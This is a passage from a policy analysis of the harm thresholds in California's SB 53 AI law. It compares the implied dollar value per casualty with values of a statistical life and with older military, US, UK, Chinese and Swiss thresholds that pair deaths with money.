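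A ratio above the VSL makes the casualty test easier to meet, relative to the dollar test, than a ratio equal to the VSL would. At $14.2 million each, just over 50 deaths amount to a loss of about $710 million, which is enough to meet SB 53's threshold. A cyberattack that destroyed $710 million of equipment and hurt nobody would have to destroy over $290 million more to meet it. California could remove the difference by lowering the dollar test to $710 million, which would widen the law, or by raising the casualty test to about 70 people, which would narrow it.

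OpenAI's 2025 framework also has a ratio above Transportation's VSL, by a much wider margin. Its most likely ratio, $100 million per casualty, is about seven times the VSL. xAI's $10 million per death is below the VSL, which makes its dollar test easier to meet than its death test. These comparisons assume that the VSL, which is based on small everyday risks, is a fair standard for a catastrophe, and economists have reasons to doubt that.

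### Adjusting for injuries

The calculation so far treats all 50 casualties as deaths, but some may be serious injuries, which people will pay much less to avoid. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) sets policies for valuing both injuries and deaths, and the department values each level of injury at a fraction of the VSL. The levels come from the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and crash researchers use to grade injuries from minor to unsurvivable.

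Multiplying the number of injuries by the fraction gives a number of life-equivalents. Fifty serious injuries, at 0.105 each, make 5.25 life-equivalents, so

$1 billion ÷ 5.25 = about $190 million per life-equivalent

That is 9.5 times the $20 million that results from counting all casualties equally, and more than 13 times Transportation's VSL. The last column below repeats the calculation for other levels, assuming all 50 casualties are at the same level.

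| Injury level | Fraction of VSL | Value at $14.2 million | Implied price per life-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.047 | $0.67 million | $426 million |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.5 million | $190 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.8 million | $75 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.4 million | $34 million |
| Death | 1 | $14.2 million | $20 million |

Transportation's value of $1.5 million for a serious injury is at least plausible when compared with HHS's values. HHS measures illness and injury in quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long people live with how healthy they are. Its central value is $726,000 per year of full health when it discounts future years at 3 percent, so $1.5 million is equivalent to losing about two years of full health.

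SB 53 doesn't tie "serious injury" to this or any other medical scale. A court might well call a badly broken arm serious even though a doctor would grade it as moderate, and the first row of the table would then apply.

Real disasters usually injure some people and kill others. In life-equivalents, the earlier example of a chemical plant attack with 12 deaths and 45 serious injuries comes to

12 + (45 × 0.105) = 16.7

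which is worth about $237 million at Transportation's VSL. Property damage of $237 million would be less than a quarter of what the dollar test requires.

More generally, if *s* is the share of casualties who die and the rest have injuries worth a fraction *f* of the VSL, then

price per life-equivalent = $20 million ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

Because *f* is less than one for any survivable injury, the adjustment can only raise the price. The price is $36 million if half of the casualties die and the rest are seriously injured, and $70 million if only a fifth die. The adjustment also turns SB 53's parity figure into a range, from about $75 million if all 50 people survive with serious injuries to $710 million if they all die.

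This adjustment makes the direction of the result for SB 53 more robust than it appeared from the table of VSLs. Only HHS's high estimate of $21.5 million was above the implied ratio, and it stays above only if at least 47 of the 50 casualties die and the others have serious injuries. The adjustment can reverse the result for New York's original RAISE Act, whose $10 million per casualty is below Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million. If more than about a third of its 100 casualties had serious injuries and the rest died, the price per life-equivalent would rise above that VSL, and the casualty test would become the easier one to meet there too.

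## Testing whether the value of a statistical life is the right yardstick

Comparing SB 53's $20 million per casualty with a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million assumes that the $20 million can be treated as a price. Many economists would question that assumption before debating which VSL to use. They would also point out that the VSL applies to small risks to individuals, and that it reflects what people would pay for safety, which is different from the cost of repairing a factory.

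### Whether the ratio is a price

Economists infer a price from a choice by looking for indifference. If a shopper is equally happy with two apples or one mango, a mango is worth two apples to them. An event with 50 casualties and no damage is on the edge of SB 53's definition, and so is an event with $1 billion of damage and no casualties. If the drafters chose these thresholds because they thought the two events equally bad, they valued a casualty at $20 million.

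The drafters could have had other reasons. Suppose a legislator values a casualty at $10 million, so that 50 casualties are as bad as $500 million of damage. The legislator also thinks that factory owners already have insurers pressing them to take precautions, so that a law about property risks achieves only half as much per dollar of harm as a law about risks to people. This legislator would set the dollar test at $1 billion. The implied ratio would be $20 million, twice the value the legislator actually puts on a casualty. More generally,

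implied ratio = value per casualty × (what the law achieves per dollar of harm to people ÷ what it achieves per dollar of harm to property)

Outsiders see only the left-hand side, so they can't recover the value per casualty unless they know the fraction.

The either/or rule is evidence against reading the thresholds as a price per casualty. SB 53 excludes the refinery fire with 45 casualties and $900 million of damage because neither figure meets its threshold. If the drafters had valued a casualty at $20 million and wanted to cover every event worse than $1 billion, they would have included the fire, since its total harm would come to $1.8 billion.

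The rule fits a scale of severity that scores each event by its casualties as a share of 50 or its damage as a share of $1 billion, whichever is larger. But on that scale, an explosion that injures 50 people and destroys $900 million of equipment is no worse than one that injures 50 people and destroys nothing, which hardly anyone believes. The drafters much more likely wanted a rule that is easy to apply than a ranking of disasters.

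This objection refutes the claim that $20 million is California's price for a life, but not the parity figure, which only describes how the rule sorts events, whatever the drafters intended. That description is only as reliable as the VSL it depends on.

### Why the VSL cannot simply be multiplied

The VSL comes from a model of one person trading money against risk. Let *w* be the person's wealth, including future earnings, and *p* the chance of dying this year. Let *u*(*w*) be the person's utility, a measure of wellbeing, if they live. Setting utility after death at zero, which ignores any wish to leave money to heirs, gives

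expected utility = (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w*)

A small rise in risk, Δ*p*, costs the person *u*(*w*) × Δ*p*. A small amount of extra money, Δ*w*, is worth (1 − *p*) × *u*′(*w*) × Δ*w*, where *u*′(*w*) is the utility of one more dollar. The two cancel out when

VSL = Δ*w* ÷ Δ*p* = *u*(*w*) ÷ [(1 − *p*) × *u*′(*w*)]

The VSL is a slope that changes as the person moves along the curve. Someone who has given up most of their wealth needs each remaining dollar more, so *u*′ is higher and the VSL is lower. If each of *n* people gets a 1/*n* reduction in risk, the total they would pay is the average of their individual slopes, as Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013) explain in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*.

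A specific utility function shows how much the curve matters. Take *u* = 8 − 1/*w*, with *w* measured in multiples of the person's starting wealth, and let that wealth be $2 million. At the start *u* is 7 and *u*′ is 1, so the VSL is 7 × $2 million = $14 million. The most this person would pay to remove a risk *p* altogether is

payment = $14 million × *p* ÷ (1 + 7*p*)

The same function gives the least the person would accept for taking on the risk.

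| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $140 | $140 | $140 |
| 1 in 100 | $140,000 | $131,000 | $152,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.4 million | $824,000 | $7 million |
| Certain death | $14 million | $1.75 million | No sum is enough |

At a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the three amounts match. For certain death, $14 million is eight times what the person would pay and far below what they would demand. No sum would compensate them for a risk above 12.5 percent, because their utility never rises above 8, however rich they become. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), a review of how people and governments treat large disasters, suggests that willingness to pay to escape certain death could be infinite. Strictly, only the compensation demanded can be infinite, because nobody can pay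 more than they can raise.

None of this changes the comparison with SB 53 much. The curvature depends on the size of the risk to each person, and the number of deaths matters only because it affects that risk. If an attack were certain to kill 50 Americans chosen at random from 340 million, each person's risk would be about 1 in 7 million. At that level of risk, multiplying by the VSL is accurate to about one part in a million.

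Survey error is a much bigger problem than curvature at this scale. In a 1982 British survey of 1,103 people that Jones-Lee and Spackman describe, the average answers implied £2.21 million per death for a risk reduction of 2 in 100,000 and only £1.21 million for 5 in 100,000. The utility function above predicts almost the same value for both.

The objection does apply when a danger is concentrated on a few people. Suppose a developer foresees an attack on one chemical plant that would give each of its 50 workers a 10 percent chance of dying. Multiplying the five expected deaths by a VSL of $14 million gives $70 million. If the workers resembled the person in the table, they would together pay about $41 million to remove the risk and would want at least $350 million to accept it. The VSL can't settle which of those two figures to use, because that depends on whether the workers have a right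 to be paid for accepting the risk or must themselves pay to remove it.

### What a billion dollars of damage costs people

SB 53's dollar test covers property damage and loss, which an insurer would measure by repair bills and market values. The VSL measures what people would pay to avoid harm, so dividing one by the other mixes an accounting loss with a willingness to pay.

Governments routinely combine property losses with what people would pay to avoid harm. The UK's official cost of road accidents, about £15 billion in 2010, adds property damage to the amounts people would pay to avoid being hurt. In Jones-Lee and Spackman's breakdown, property damage made up about 32 percent of the total and willingness to pay about 56 percent. The transport department thought that drivers under-report damage so heavily that it might be the largest item. Combining the two is harmless for a dented car,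 because an owner who can have a bumper replaced for $600 would pay about $600, plus something for the inconvenience, to avoid the dent.

A $1 billion disaster is different, because it matters who bears the loss. If insurance and taxes spread the cost over all Americans, each loses about $3 and would pay almost exactly that much to avoid the loss. If 1,000 uninsured households instead each lose $1 million, half of what they own, the utility function above implies that they would pay twice the expected loss to avoid the risk. The recorded loss is still $1 billion, but it is as bad as a $2 billion loss spread over all Americans, so the implied ratio becomes $40 million per casualty. Accounting can also overstate a loss, for example when an insurer replaces a fifteen-year-old turbine with a better one.

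Losing money also causes deaths indirectly, because poorer people spend less on their health and safety. Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, gave a formula for how much spending leads to one death:

cost per induced death = VSL ÷ share of each extra dollar that people spend on health

The reasoning is that people already buy health and safety up to the point where another $14.2 million, say, would save one statistical life. If they cut that spending by 10 cents for every dollar of income they lose, it takes $142 million of lost income to remove $14.2 million of protection. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) estimates the figure for 2019 at $108.5 million of lost income per death, with a range of $83.1 million to $133.8 million. At that rate, a loss of $1 billion would lead to about nine deaths, spread across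 the country among people who couldn't be identified.

The cost per death depends heavily on the theory used to estimate it. Studies that compare incomes with death rates directly give a much lower figure, $8 million to $26 million in 2015 dollars. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) explains that these estimates are probably too low, because illness also makes people poor. It also cites a study of Swedish lottery winners that found no effect of wealth on adult mortality, which would imply a higher cost per death. The reasoning caused controversy in 1992, when the White House budget office held up a workplace air-quality rule because its cost might kill more people than the rule saved. Two of the office's analysts ended up testifying before Congress.

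Adding the nine deaths to the $1 billion would double-count them, since the value people place on their money already reflects the health care they would buy with it. The $108.5 million figure is a ceiling on spending per life saved, not a rival estimate of the VSL, because spending above that level causes more deaths than it prevents.

Someone who cared only about the number of deaths would match 50 deaths with a dollar test of $5.4 billion. SB 53's $1 billion is far below that ceiling, as it should be if people also value money for things other than survival. OpenAI's 2025 framework comes close to its equivalent ceiling. On its most likely reading, $200 billion of damage would induce about 1,800 deaths, close to the roughly 2,000 at which its casualty test starts. This is probably a coincidence of round numbers.

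### Fifty deaths in one event

Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies expected deaths by the VSL, so 50 deaths in one explosion count the same as 50 deaths in 50 car crashes. Many officials have assumed that the public finds the explosion worse. In 1994 British Rail used expert judgement to set a value of £2 million per death for risks that affected many people who had little control over them. It kept the ordinary road figure of £715,330 for accidents such as a single fall from a platform.

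After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground consulted its passengers to learn how much more it should spend on preventing disasters than on preventing single deaths. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) report the study in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, and Jones-Lee and Spackman give its details. Researchers held 30 focus groups in early 1994 and had each member answer individually. Of 222 people, 20 percent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67 percent disagreed. Rheinberger and Treich report in their review that 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. This overstates the result, because people who thought the two equally bad would also have disagreed.

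The researchers then offered two safety schemes that would each prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years. Forty-six percent preferred the scheme that prevented small accidents, 23 percent preferred the one that prevented large accidents, and 31 percent thought them equally good. People with a preference also said how many deaths the other scheme would have to prevent to be as good. On average, they valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. The researchers later adopted an averaging method they considered less biased, which gave 0.79.

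Some participants doubted that money could prevent large accidents at all, since each has its own unpredictable cause, so these answers don't purely measure how bad people think large accidents are. Still, the answers show no sign of the premium that British Rail had assumed, and since 2003 the British rail industry has used the same value per death that is used for roads.

In Sweden, Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell (2013) asked 453 members of the public and 194 officials, mostly in fire and rescue services, to choose between two projects as if they were making policy. One project would prevent a single large accident and the other would prevent many small ones, and both would save the same number of lives. Members of the public most often chose to prevent the small accidents. Among the officials, about 40 percent chose each project and 20 percent were indifferent. Legislators might therefore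 care more about large events than the people they represent do.

The 19 results from such studies in Rheinberger and Treich's table mostly agree with the London study. In thirteen, people accepted the more catastrophic option, in three they avoided it, and three were mixed. In a 1984 experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, more than 70 percent of several hundred students preferred reducing single-death accidents to reducing accidents that kill 300. The exceptions include a study of 22 senior French officials and a survey with questions about nuclear power, which many people dread.

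All of these choices are hypothetical, and wording can reverse them. In the best-known example, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain option, but when the same outcomes were described as deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble.

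Slovic attributes part of the pattern to numbing, in which people can't feel the difference between 100 deaths and 1,000, so the larger accident seems less than ten times as bad. If numbing is why people accept catastrophes, a government has little reason to copy their judgment.

A better reason not to give extra weight to deaths that happen together comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote. Suppose a family of four must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. Each person's risk is the same however they divide up, but if they fly together and the plane crashes, hardly anyone will be left to grieve. But there are also good reasons to give such deaths extra weight. Fifty burn victims in one night can overwhelm a city's hospitals, and a first mass-casualty attack planned with an AI model would be evidence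 that others might follow.

Applying the London ratio of 0.98 would lower SB 53's parity figure from $710 million to $696 million, and the ratio of 0.79 would lower it to $561 million. Accounting for lack of control would raise it. The same passengers valued preventing a death in a small Underground accident 1.51 times as much as preventing one on the road, or 1.16 times as much with the later averaging method. In later surveys, Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, found that respondents valued preventing deaths caused by a failure of the rail system more than preventing deaths caused by an adult victim's own irresponsibility.

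Victims of an AI-assisted attack would have no control over it either. Multiplying the VSL by 1.51 would raise the parity figure to $1.07 billion, slightly above California's $1 billion threshold. Multipliers from London commuters in 1994 can't establish the right number for AI disasters, but they give an idea of how large the corrections might be. A correction of this size could close the gap between the VSL and SB 53's ratio, which is 1.4 times the VSL if every casualty dies, but not the gap for OpenAI's ratio, which is about seven times the VSL.

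### Disasters that affect a whole country

Most of the survey evidence concerns risks to fewer than 1,000 people. The case for treating deaths that occur together differently from separate deaths is stronger for much larger disasters. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares 200 certain deaths with a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million Americans die. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein thinks losing most of the country would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people, presumably partly because of what would happen to the survivors.

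The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck model both deaths and lost consumption. Economists usually treat a catastrophe as a fall in consumption, the goods and services that people use. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains that such a fall slightly reduces everyone's utility, while a deadly catastrophe takes all utility from the people it kills. Their later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) to convert the deaths into an equally bad fall in consumption.

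The utility function from earlier gives a simple version of the conversion. If a fraction *q* of the population will die and nobody knows who, everyone faces a risk of *q*, and the equivalent loss is

fraction of wealth lost = 7*q* ÷ (1 + 7*q*)

For a disaster that kills 1 percent of Americans, the formula gives an equivalent loss of 6.5 percent of everyone's wealth, close to the 7 percent from multiplying deaths by the VSL. For one that kills 10 percent, the formula gives 41 percent and multiplication gives 70 percent. For 50 deaths, the formula gives $700 million, which matches SB 53's parity figure at a VSL of $14 million. A disaster would have to kill nearly 5 million Americans before multiplying by the VSL overstated the equivalent loss by 10 percent.

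Martin and Pindyck find that people would give up 10 percent or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. They would give up that much partly because they also face the risk of severe economic contractions, and the risk of pandemics raises what they would pay to avoid losses of consumption. Large losses of life and money therefore can't be valued separately and then compared, but a threshold with two independent tests treats them as separate.

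The Stanford economist Charles Jones has taken VSL reasoning all the way to human extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from a VSL of $10 million. To avoid a 1 percent risk of death, that implies a payment of $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head. Jones doesn't stop at this multiplication. In the full model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time extinction risk that arrives after ten years. At Jones's baseline values, the remaining risk when they spend a share *s* of GDP each year is

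risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−10*s*)

The risk is 1 percent with no spending, and no amount of spending brings it below 0.5 percent. The best *s* makes another dollar of spending worth as much as another dollar of consumption.

A shortcut formula puts the best amount to spend on reducing the risk at 40 percent of GDP a year, while the exact answer is 15.8 percent. The shortcut treats the value of an extra dollar of consumption as constant, although it rises as people give up more consumption. It also understates how quickly extra spending loses its effect. The error is much smaller with a starting risk of 0.5 percent, where the shortcut gives about 10 percent and the exact solution 8.3 percent. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. On average, the best amount was 8.1 percent of GDP, even with no weight on future generations. In a third of the runs it was zero, because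 the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

Jones makes the best case for using the VSL at a large scale, because Jones calibrates a curve with it and then uses that curve to value large risks. The remaining weakness is that wages for slightly dangerous jobs reveal the curve's slope at only one point, so Jones has to assume the rest of its shape. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion from standard cost-benefit analysis in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, arguing that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, whatever they think about the far future.

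In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier doubts that society values extinction as the sum of individual deaths, and she tests the idea on asteroid defense. She uses a deliberately generous figure of $3 billion for US spending on finding and deflecting asteroids, and roughly estimates that this spending cut the risk to the whole population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people, that is about 4,100 expected deaths avoided, at about $0.75 million each. Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million is ten times as high.

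Chevalier suggests that people may think extinction is less bad than the sum of its deaths, or may be poor at judging tiny probabilities. Countries may also leave the spending to one another. Misjudged probabilities and reliance on other countries seem more plausible explanations for a tenfold gap, given that only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. The $0.75 million is also an implied ratio that nobody in Congress chose, so it is no better evidence of what a life is worth to Americans than SB 53's $20 million.

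### Comparing ratios with each other

Two ratios can be compared without the VSL. Whether the true value of avoiding a death were $7 million or $30 million, the implied ratio in New York's first RAISE Act would still be half that in its replacement. Either the state changed its judgement within three months, or the two ratios never reflected a judgement about how many dollars of damage are equivalent to a death.

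*Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* recommends this kind of exercise for government generally. Agencies and legislatures have made many decisions that in effect trade dollars against deaths, and analysing them could make later decisions more consistent. For AI thresholds, the analysis could start with OpenAI's 2025 framework, whose ratio is about five times SB 53's. The company may have a good reason for the difference, perhaps that an economy recovers from large losses more easily than a small firm does. Or perhaps someone just chose two phrases that sounded large enough. Outsiders can ask the company to explain the ratio.

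The comparison works only between thresholds that count the same things. xAI's $10 million is per death, while the $10 million in New York's first RAISE Act is per casualty, which includes injuries. If a tenth of the Act's 100 casualties died and the rest had serious injuries, they would equal only about 19 life-equivalents, and the Act's figure would be about $51 million per life-equivalent. Comparisons of one law over time must also account for changes in the value of a dollar, even if the law's wording stays the same.

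## Comparing the ratio with older thresholds that pair deaths and money

Safety officials paired deaths with money long before anyone wrote an AI law. Their systems imply ratios from about $0.5 million per death in China's classes of work accident to about $140 million in a US assessment of national risks. SB 53's $20 million per death falls inside that range, but so would almost any figure, because the highest ratio is about 300 times the lowest.

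The ratios vary because the death and dollar figures in most of these systems seem to have been set for separate reasons. The three American systems also use a threshold of one death, so their ratios depend only on the dollar figure.

### Two US military scales

Military engineers use the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) to find and reduce hazards in equipment. The standard classifies a hazard as "catastrophic" if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a monetary loss of at least $10 million. Any one of these is enough, so the implied ratio is $10 million per death. The Department amended the standard in September 2023 as part of its work on civilian harm. A 2024 presentation published by NDIA, a defence industry association, describes a working group that would recommend whether to revise the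 standard, cancel it or replace parts of it.

Engineers combine the severity category with a probability to get a risk level. Suppose a valve is unlikely to fail during its life but could, which counts as "remote". The risk is "serious" if the failure could kill someone or destroy $10 million of equipment, but "medium" if the worst it could do is destroy $9 million of equipment. An official must accept either risk before anyone is exposed to it, but a serious risk also needs formal agreement from a representative of the equipment's users.

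The standard therefore treats one death and a $10 million loss alike in deciding who must agree. It also treats one death and 300 deaths alike, because catastrophic is the highest category. The $10 million is the threshold for that category, so it can't be multiplied by the number of people on board.

The money test also differs from SB 53's because "monetary loss" includes the estimated cost of injuries and illness as well as repairs and cleanup. A crash that does $9.5 million of damage and causes injuries costing $600,000 would meet the test.

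The military standard's $10 million threshold, which is paired with one death, probably did not come from a VSL, although it is close to the Department of Transportation's VSL of $9.1 million for 2012. The previous edition, from 2000, paired one death with $1 million, and the military is unlikely to have decided twelve years later that a life was worth ten times as much. The new edition's thresholds are $100,000, $1 million and $10 million. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing on that edition, explained that the dollar values had gone up "logarithmically" to reflect what military programmes then cost, but gave no reason for pairing a death with the highest one.

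The Department has a separate scale for accidents that have already happened, which it calls mishaps. The Naval Safety Command lists the current classes, whose cost figures date from October 2019. A Class A mishap involves a death or permanent total disability, at least $2.5 million of damage, or a destroyed aircraft. The implied ratio is $2.5 million per death, a quarter of the ratio in the Department's design standard.

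| Harm to people | Dollar figure in MIL-STD-882E | Dollar figure in the mishap classes |
|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent total disability | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Permanent partial disability, or three people in hospital | $1 million | $600,000 |
| Injury that causes lost work time | $100,000 | $60,000 |

The design standard's dollar thresholds are 4 times the mishap scale's in the top row and 1.7 times in the other two. If the Department simply valued people more highly when it designed equipment than when it investigated accidents, the ratio would be the same in every row. The ratio is larger in the top row because the mishap scale goes up only about fourfold at the last step, while the design standard goes up tenfold, as it did at the step before. The $10 million threshold is therefore probably so high partly because it is the next round number on a scale that rises tenfold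 at each step.

A mishap's class affects how the military investigates it. Gill noted that the offices that manage equipment programmes must support investigations of Class A and B mishaps involving their systems. The services also use the classes to calculate the accident rates by which they measure their progress. The Department of Defense's *Revision to Cost Thresholds for Accident Severity Classification* (2009) raised the Class A figure from $1 million to $2 million and required the services to recalculate their 2002 accident rates with the new figures. The services were trying to cut those rates by 75 percent, and without the recalculation, the higher threshold would have counted as an improvement in safety.

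The same memo attributes an earlier increase, from $500,000 to $1 million in 1989, to the rising cost of military systems. The other conditions, including the rule that any death is Class A, stayed the same in 2009. The implied ratio doubled then because aircraft and ships had become more expensive to repair.

The death threshold couldn't have been adjusted to match, because one death is the smallest possible number. At a VSL of $14.2 million, $2.5 million equals about 0.18 of a death. To bring the ratio up to the VSL, the Department would have to raise the cost threshold to $14.2 million, which would exclude a $10 million ship fire from the top class if nobody was badly hurt. The Department evidently wants to know about every death and every $2.5 million loss, but this doesn't imply that it would trade a sailor's life for $2.5 million.

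### A US assessment that refused to convert

In 2011 the US government compared the main threats to the country, from floods to nuclear terrorism, to help decide what emergency services should prepare for. The Department of Homeland Security's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) set a minimum size for many of the events, below which they didn't count as national:

- Earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and wildfires had to cause more than $100 million in direct economic losses.
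- A dam failure had to kill at least one person.
- Accidental food contamination had to put at least 100 people in hospital and require a response in several states.
- A cyberattack on data had to cause at least $1 billion in losses.
- A cyberattack with physical effects had to kill at least one person or cause at least $100 million in losses.

Only the last of these pairs deaths with money for the same event, and its implied ratio is $100 million per death, or about $140 million in 2025 dollars. But the Department explained that it had never treated economic and casualty thresholds as equivalent, and that "dollar values were not assigned to fatalities". It reported deaths, injuries, economic costs, displacement, psychological distress and environmental damage separately because it considered a single measure infeasible. Officials could then apply their own judgement to the results.

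The warning was sensible because dividing one hazard's threshold by another's gives a result that depends on which hazards are chosen. Dividing the $100 million threshold for a flood by the threshold of 100 hospitalized food-poisoning patients gives $1 million per hospital stay. Dividing the $1 billion threshold for a data attack by the threshold of one death from a dam failure gives $1 billion per death.

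The Department of Homeland Security's fuller documentation, *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015), explains that the project team ultimately used its judgement to set the thresholds, strongly influenced by available data and past practice. Some reviewers thought the thresholds were low for a catastrophe, but higher ones would have left too few past events to estimate the risks.

The exact threshold often has little effect on yearly totals. In the Department's example, ten incidents over ten years kill 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 200 people. The risk is 22.5 deaths a year if every fatal incident counts, and 20 if only incidents with at least 100 deaths count. The two figures are close because one disaster causes 200 of the 225 deaths. A team that mainly wanted yearly totals therefore had little reason to worry about where to set each threshold, or whether the thresholds for deaths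 and dollars matched.

Food contamination had a higher threshold for a different reason. The assessment was meant to identify events that would overwhelm normal arrangements, and health services routinely deal with ordinary food poisoning, which causes an estimated 3,000 deaths and 128,000 hospital stays in the US every year. Deaths from salmonella are as bad for the people who die as deaths from a burst dam, but they place very different demands on emergency planners.

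The Department of Homeland Security's update, the *2015 Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), paid more attention to long-term trends. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, have since adopted the older economic threshold to separate minor failures from serious loss of control over AI.

### British impact levels and Chinese accident classes

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, assesses the most serious risks facing the country. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that each sudden risk gets an impact score from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The score depends on the worst consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. Planners use the impact score with a likelihood score to set priorities, but it imposes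 no legal duty by itself.

A score of 3, or "moderate", means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Cyberattacks on water infrastructure have this score. Since 200 deaths is an upper limit, the fairest match is the upper limit of "hundreds of millions", which is £1 billion:

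£1 billion ÷ 200 = £5 million per death, or about $6.5 million at $1.30 to the pound

That is roughly two and a half times the UK Treasury's value for a prevented death, which is about £2 million. The guide says common scales let planners compare different threats, but its account of the method doesn't explain how the government matched deaths with pounds.

China's pairing has direct legal consequences. A 2007 regulation of the State Council, the country's cabinet, sorts work accidents into four classes by deaths, serious injuries or direct economic loss. Meeting any one test is enough. The class determines which level of government investigates, from the county for the smallest accidents to the State Council or a department it authorises for the largest. It also affects the fine. These are the minimums for the top three classes:

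| Class | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct loss | Loss per death | Loss per serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Especially serious | 30 | 100 | 100 million yuan | 3.3 million yuan | 1 million yuan |
| Serious | 10 | 50 | 50 million yuan | 5 million yuan | 1 million yuan |
| Relatively serious | 3 | 10 | 10 million yuan | 3.3 million yuan | 1 million yuan |

At 7 yuan to the dollar, the top class implies about $480,000 per death and $140,000 per serious injury. Lower incomes in China, especially in 2007, probably explain part of the difference from the American figures.

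The last column is regular because the thresholds are 10, 50 and 100 for serious injuries and 10, 50 and 100 million yuan for losses. Someone may have decided that a serious injury was worth a million yuan, or may simply have reused the same numbers. The regulation contains no explanation. The deaths column is less regular, with one death equivalent to between 3.3 and 5 serious injuries, compared with about 9.5 on the US Department of Transportation's scale.

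### Switzerland's stated cost per death

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection explicitly converts deaths into money. For its national risk analysis, experts imagine a specific disaster and estimate the harm on about a dozen indicators, such as deaths, injuries, damaged ecosystems and lost property. The office multiplies each amount by a stated cost per unit, based on what society would pay to avoid one more unit of that harm, and adds up the results in francs. The cost per death is about 5 million francs, or about $6 million at $1.25 to the franc. The exact figure is in the current edition of the method.

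The three invented events that illustrated SB 53's either/or rule look quite different under this approach. The table assumes that every casualty is a death.

| Event | Deaths and property loss | Total at $6 million per death | Total at $14.2 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack | 60 deaths, $5 million | $365 million | $857 million |
| Wrecked industrial equipment | No deaths, $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
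| Refinery fire | 45 deaths, $900 million | $1.17 billion | $1.54 billion |

At the approximate Swiss rate, the fire is almost as bad as the wrecked equipment and about three times as bad as the chemical attack, yet SB 53 leaves out only the fire. The fire overtakes the wrecked equipment at about $6.7 million per death, so it is the worst of the three at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. A critic who thinks the Swiss rate is too low can substitute another and see what changes, but the British and Chinese systems provide no comparable rate to dispute.

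### Why the ratios differ so much

For systems still in use, the table below converts currencies but does not adjust for inflation, because their printed figures apply in today's money. It adjusts the 2011 assessment for inflation to 2025 dollars.

| System | Pair | What it affects | Ratio per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, especially serious accident | 30 deaths or 100 million yuan | Who investigates, and the fine | $0.48 million |
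| US military, Class A mishap | 1 death or $2.5 million | Investigation and accident rates | $2.5 million |
| Switzerland, national risk analysis | Stated cost per death | Total loss assigned to each hazard | About $6 million |
| UK register, top of "moderate" | 200 deaths or about £1 billion | Planning priorities | About $6.5 million |
| MIL-STD-882E, catastrophic hazard | 1 death or $10 million | Level of scrutiny before use | $10 million |
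| 2011 US assessment, physical cyberattack | 1 death or $100 million | Inclusion in the assessment | About $140 million |

Differences in date explain little of this variation. Prices in each country have risen by less than half since its government set the figures, and the Pentagon's 2019 ratio is lower than its 2012 one. The type of hazard explains some of it, since the damage threshold in the 2011 assessment was ten times as high for a data attack as for a flood. But the ratios in the two military scales differ by a factor of four even though the scales cover many of the same accidents.

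The purpose of each system explains its ratio better. Among the American systems, the dollar figure is lowest for a loss that deserves a full investigation, higher for one that would hurt an equipment programme, and highest for one that matters to the whole country. Each system pairs its figure with a single death, so the ratio rises too. The British register also deals with national disasters, but its ratio is far lower than the 2011 assessment's because its death figure is 200 instead of one. Six systems are too few to be sure, but the size of the death figure seems to explain the ratios as much as the designers' views on the value of life do.

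This excuse doesn't apply to the AI thresholds. A drafter who starts with one death can't choose a smaller number, but California could have picked 40 or 70 people instead of 50. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) defines severe harm from AI as losses above $1 billion or 100 to 1,000 deaths, which was also a free choice and implies $1 million to $10 million per death.

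### Thresholds that catch different events

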